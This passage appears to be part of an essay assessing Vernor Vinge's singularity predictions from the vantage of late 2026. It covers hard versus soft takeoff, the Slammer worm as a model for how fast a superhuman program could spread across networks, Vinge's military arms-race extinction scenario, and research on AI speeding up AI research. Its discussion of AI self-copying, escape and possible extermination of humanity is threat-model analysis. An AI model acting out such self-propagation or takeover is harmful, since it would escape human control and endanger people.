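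This section instead uses his 2010 definition: creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". This standard is demanding because a creature fails it if people are still ahead in even one dimension. In the *Spectrum* essay, Vinge borrowed a gentler picture from the economist Robin Hanson, in which the tasks that only humans can do were once a continent and had become a group of islands by the end of the 1900s. Vinge asked whether any island was safe from the rising water.

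### The forecast in December 2026

No mind met Vinge's definition in 2023, so his belief that people would create one within thirty years was wrong. His claim about "technological means" is harder to judge. Today's leading AI systems descend from those that laboratories were training in 2023. If the methods behind them eventually produce superhuman intelligence, the means arguably existed in 2023.

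The claim about 2030 has four years left. Nothing superhuman arrived before 2005, and no disaster has been large enough to excuse the prediction if it fails (the Covid-19 pandemic killed millions of people but didn't hold computing back). Machines can now do much of the work that Hanson's archipelago represented as dry land. AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, they write most of the code at the leading laboratories, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Some of this work is superhuman, but AI doesn't surpass people in every dimension.

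No one yet knows whether AI will overtake people at the remaining tasks by 2030. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. In it, all the authors say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That second milestone is close to Vinge's definition and would come more than two years before 2030. But their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. They are extending a trend, with the risks Vinge described, and they have just moved their dates much earlier. Before this update, even the author who expected AI to replace the best researchers soonest gave only even odds of it happening before 2029.

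Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, while Vinge's assumed only that no disaster would intervene. He thought governments could not stop progress towards the singularity. If governments agree to slow AI down and 2030 passes without a superhuman mind, he will have been wrong about both the date and the politics.

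## Did Vinge expect a sudden or a gradual change?

Vinge hoped for a gradual change but thought a sudden one was a real possibility. It is less clear how probable he considered the sudden one. In September 1998 he ranked it first among the outcomes he could foresee, but by March 2008 he called it only "imaginable".

None of this evidence comes from San Jose. The only remark about speed that Wood reports Vinge making there is Moravec's line about riding the curve, which assumes a gradual change. MIRI's recording has not been checked on this point. The sources closest in date are Vinge's June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* essay and his March 2008 interview with Orban.

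### Hard and soft takeoff

In lecture notes, Vinge (2005) asked how long the transition through the singularity would take and described two possibilities. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" and has no obvious precursors. He listed Kurzweil and Moravec under the soft version. He listed Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", in which a researcher's engineered cells become intelligent and spread, under the hard version. A change that took three months would fit neither definition.

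Vinge told Orban that the hard version sounded "very scary." Most of his friends who talked about the singularity found it "terribly unlikely" that everything could happen so fast. He thought it less implausible than they did, but added, "I'm not saying that's the way it's going to be."

Three months later, in *IEEE Spectrum*, he described how it might start. A research group tries variations on its general theory until one experiment works, and the result transforms the world within hours. Vinge called this hard takeoff a possibility. He used the word "probably" about the cause, which he expected to be intentional research. Gizmodo misapplied the word when it introduced the passage, saying that the singularity would "probably" be a hard takeoff.

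### From hunters to worms

Vinge starts from the rise of humans among the animals, the most recent event he considered comparable. Predators get better at catching a new kind of prey through natural selection, which takes many generations. A band of Stone Age hunters could work out a method in one season and teach it to their children. Vinge stressed to Orban that he meant people long before agriculture, and that they must already have looked "preternaturally fast" to the animals around them. He speculated that something smarter than humans might have "an equivalent speed up" over humans.

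In 1993 Vinge wrote that humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. A hard takeoff needs a speedup over humans of about the same size. A century has roughly 877,000 hours, so a mind that made a century of human progress in 100 hours would be working about 8,800 times as fast as people do.

But the comparison is about what humans did once they were clever, and natural selection took millions of years to make them clever. The comparison is therefore better evidence that a superhuman mind would change the world quickly than that one would appear quickly. The faster mental trials that Vinge expected of such a mind would also help only where it already had an accurate model of its subject. Otherwise it would have to run experiments, and faster thinking would not shorten the wait for a result such as a ripe crop.

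Vinge's other evidence was Slammer, a program that copied itself between computers on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. He recalled that it had reached nearly all its possible targets in about 20 minutes. He suggested that if a superhuman mind arose on a network, it might improve itself in an afternoon instead of over decades.

The Slammer worm spread faster than Vinge remembered. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. In the first minute the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, and it eventually reached at least 75,000. Starting from a single machine, that takes a little over 16 doublings, or about 2.3 minutes at the initial rate. The worm took longer in practice because after about three minutes its own traffic was filling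 parts of the network, and more and more of its attempts reached machines it had already infected.

An earlier worm, Code Red, searched for victims in the same way but doubled only every 37 minutes. At that rate it would have needed about ten hours to reach 75,000 machines. Moore and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two programs used the network. Code Red had to wait for each target to answer before infecting it, while Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet and didn't wait for a reply.

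A superhuman program is very unlikely to fit into 404 bytes. Suppose it takes up a terabyte and each machine has a connection of 100 megabits per second, a speed the Slammer study uses as an example. Sending one copy then takes about 22 hours. If every machine that has a copy keeps sending it to new machines, the number of copies doubles every 22 hours and reaches 16 within 100 hours. Modern data centres have far faster connections, so this calculation doesn't rule out rapid spread. But the receiving machines must also be powerful enough to run the program, whereas Slammer could use almost any server that had the flaw.

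Copying a program also doesn't make it more intelligent. The last copy of Slammer could do only what the first could, and the copies interfered with one another. Copies of an intelligent program would be more useful because they could divide up research, and 75,000 copies with the skill of a good engineer could do the work of a very large laboratory. Human skill has never spread that way because every new engineer needs years of education. Slammer therefore supports the part of Vinge's case that says a capable program's numbers could grow very quickly, but it provides no evidence about how long the programs would then take to design a better one.

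### Why Vinge feared the fast version

If the change takes several years, people can notice mistakes, argue about them and change course. They might also become more intelligent, which was part of Vinge's case for intelligence amplification (IA). In 1998 he wrote that if the takeoff was soft, speculating about what superhuman minds might be like was "a matter of life and death", presumably because people would still have time to use the answers.

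He did not think a slower change would be comfortable. He told Orban that one part of society might absorb immense changes and move away from the rest. That possibility unsettled him, though he expected these people and their machines to be more benign than most elites of the past.

A hard takeoff would leave no time for any of this. Vinge compared its warning signs to those of an avalanche or an earthquake, and thought the event might be "beyond any rational planning". The avalanche is the more helpful comparison because forecasters can tell that a slope is dangerous, but not which skier will set it off or when, so any protection has to be in place beforehand. At a 2005 talk on the subject, Vinge offered to sell insurance to an audience member who asked how to make money from a hard takeoff.

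Slammer illustrates how little people can do once such an event has started. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the year before, and three of the researchers who later measured the worm had already predicted that worms could spread this fast. Many administrators had not installed the patch. Administrators responded quickly, blocking the worm's traffic at many sites within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every vulnerable machine.

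Vinge imagined that a hard takeoff might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing coup, or as the climax of a military arms race. He had worked out the arms race scenario in his 1998 replies to commentators. Two states each have a military programme to build a superhuman mind, and both are convinced that whoever finishes first wins for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology. In the last few hours of the race, both sides take enormous risks, and Vinge thought this "might be a real extinction event."

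Much of the harm in this story comes from the belief in a hard takeoff. If a one-day lead decides everything, a laboratory that spends a day on safety tests may lose, whereas if the change takes ten years, a day hardly matters and both sides have time to be careful. Both sides would be just as reckless if they held this belief and it was wrong. When Richard Marshall later asked Vinge which kind of takeoff was more likely, Vinge named the Internet route as a plausible soft takeoff. He thought the other routes could be hard or soft, and that an arms race might determine which.

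In 2007, Vinge gave a figure shorter than 100 hours, but in answer to a different question. In his talk to the Long Now Foundation, he said he was not convinced that AIs would exterminate humanity. He thought they would be wise enough to keep people as a backup, since humans can function without being connected to a vast network. Stewart Brand then asked how long AIs would be smart enough to exterminate humanity but not yet wise enough to keep it, and Vinge replied, "About four hours."

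So the four hours are one dangerous stage within the takeoff. The answer was probably half a joke, but it makes sense only if the AIs are improving very fast, because otherwise they would remain at that stage for months or years. It also isn't very reassuring, since the Slammer worm needed only ten minutes to spread.

### The objections of 1998

Vinge had already defended his views on speed against well-informed critics. In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the singularity, and 13 did. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* collects their comments and Vinge's replies. A public mailing-list debate followed in September.

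Hanson's own objection was about diminishing returns. He wrote that some people picture an engineer that makes itself 1% smarter, then uses the extra intelligence to do it again slightly faster. If the first improvement takes a month and every later one requires the same amount of work, each takes about 1% less time than the one before. Even infinitely many improvements would then take only 101 months in total, so the engineer would be infinitely intelligent after about eight and a half years.

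This result depends on the work staying equally hard. If each improvement requires 1% more work than the last, the extra difficulty cancels the extra intelligence, so every step takes a month and intelligence grows at a steady 1% a month. If each requires 2% more, the steps take longer and longer. Hanson thought difficulty usually rises, because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and factory workers improve more slowly the longer they do a job. His best example was chip design. Engineers had been using better computers to design better computers for decades, yet Moore's law had not sped up.

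That example is close to the loop Vinge had in mind, but humans still did much of the thinking, and their ability did not double every two years. A loop without humans could behave differently. Hanson's argument therefore shows that smarter engineers don't automatically lead to an explosion, but it leaves open whether one would happen.

The philosopher Max More questioned whether superhuman intelligence would quickly follow human-level AI, since humans have always had human-level intelligence and haven't worked out how to increase it much. He also doubted that a superhuman mind could transform the world within weeks, because it would need money, equipment and the cooperation of slower people and institutions.

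Vinge replied to More that he still thought the transition would be "superfast", but that he hoped for a slow one, which would be "ever so much safer". In his experience, most people had more trouble believing in human-level machines than in the step beyond them. He answered the point about institutions in replies to two other commentators. He told the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford that superhuman creatures would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the humans left behind. He told the researcher Anders Sandberg that there would be an era of "throw-away" infrastructure, so superior and easy to install that owners of older infrastructure would have to give it up.

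These replies depend on the kind of technology. Software can replace other software overnight, but power stations and chip factories still take years to build, and AI companies in 2026 need many of both. More's second doubt has held up well so far, though it applies less to a mind that improves its own software on the machines it already has.

In *Singularity* (Vinge, 1998), a message to the mailing list on 15 September, Vinge ranked the possible outcomes by likelihood, although he called betting on the subject "really foolish". He put a "very hard takeoff" first, by the route he later called Digital Gaia. Second was no singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. IA and a group mind of people and computers, which he expected to develop gently, tied for third.

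This ranking shows where he and Hanson differed. Vinge took diminishing returns seriously, and his logarithmic law of software is an extreme case of them. But he mostly treated them as a reason the singularity might never happen, whereas Hanson and More thought they would make it slow.

Vinge's language became more cautious between 1998 and 2008, but he may not have changed his mind. He told Marshall that his overall opinions had not changed very much over the years. He may simply have been less willing to give odds to an interviewer than to a mailing list.

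The disagreement continued around the time of the summit. In *IEEE Spectrum*, Rodney Brooks predicted that machines would become more intelligent generation by generation, and that the singularity would be "a period, not an event". Jeff Hawkins, an entrepreneur who was building software modelled on the brain, argued in the same issue that intelligence depends largely on experience and training, which would prevent a runaway increase in intelligence. Late in 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky began a long online debate about whether AIs could improve themselves very quickly. James Miller, who had spoken in San Jose, contributed as a guest.

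### AI that speeds up AI research

Researchers can now study part of this question directly, because AI helps improve AI. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test improvements to programs. It made one important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

The difference between those two percentages is a general obstacle to a hard takeoff. If AI did 90% of research instantly and the other 10% took as long as before, research would go only ten times as fast. Fitting a century of progress into 100 hours would require the slow part to shrink to about a ten-thousandth of the work. A very clever AI might find ways around many of the slow steps, but it would need to avoid nearly all of them.

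Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson returned to Hanson's objection in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort doubles. If it doubles more than once, AI systems that improve their own software will do so faster and faster, even with a fixed supply of chips. If it doubles less than once, they will slow down. In Hanson's example, the dividing line is where each 1% improvement takes 1% more work than the last. Eth and Davidson concluded from past progress that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

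Past progress, however, came from researchers who had more and more computing power for their experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to separate the effects of research labor and computing power, using data from four leading AI laboratories. In one version of their analysis, extra researchers could largely make up for a shortage of computing power, which would make an explosion driven by software alone plausible. In another, which accounted for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, extra researchers could hardly make up for the shortage, and such an explosion would be very unlikely.

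Measuring the speed-up inside a laboratory is also difficult. In 2025 the research organisation METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is out of date. But the programmers' misjudgement of their own speed is still a reason to be cautious about the estimate behind the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027.

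Ege Erdil is among the researchers who expect a longer wait. In a November 2026 debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil was sceptical by the standards of 2026 but did not dismiss the possibility of such AI within about two years.

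Neither forecast is about a takeoff of 100 hours. An explosion that lasted a year would be far too slow to count as Vinge's hard takeoff and might be too fast to count as his soft one. A date also doesn't show how fast the change would be, since AI could overtake people in 2040 after a decade of steady progress or a single week of rapid progress.

The other half of Vinge's definition, the lack of obvious precursors, already looks doubtful. AI has improved in public for years, and governments and newspapers constantly discuss its next steps. The last step could still surprise most people, because the leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they release. Researchers at one laboratory might watch a system improve for six months before everyone else learned of it in an afternoon.
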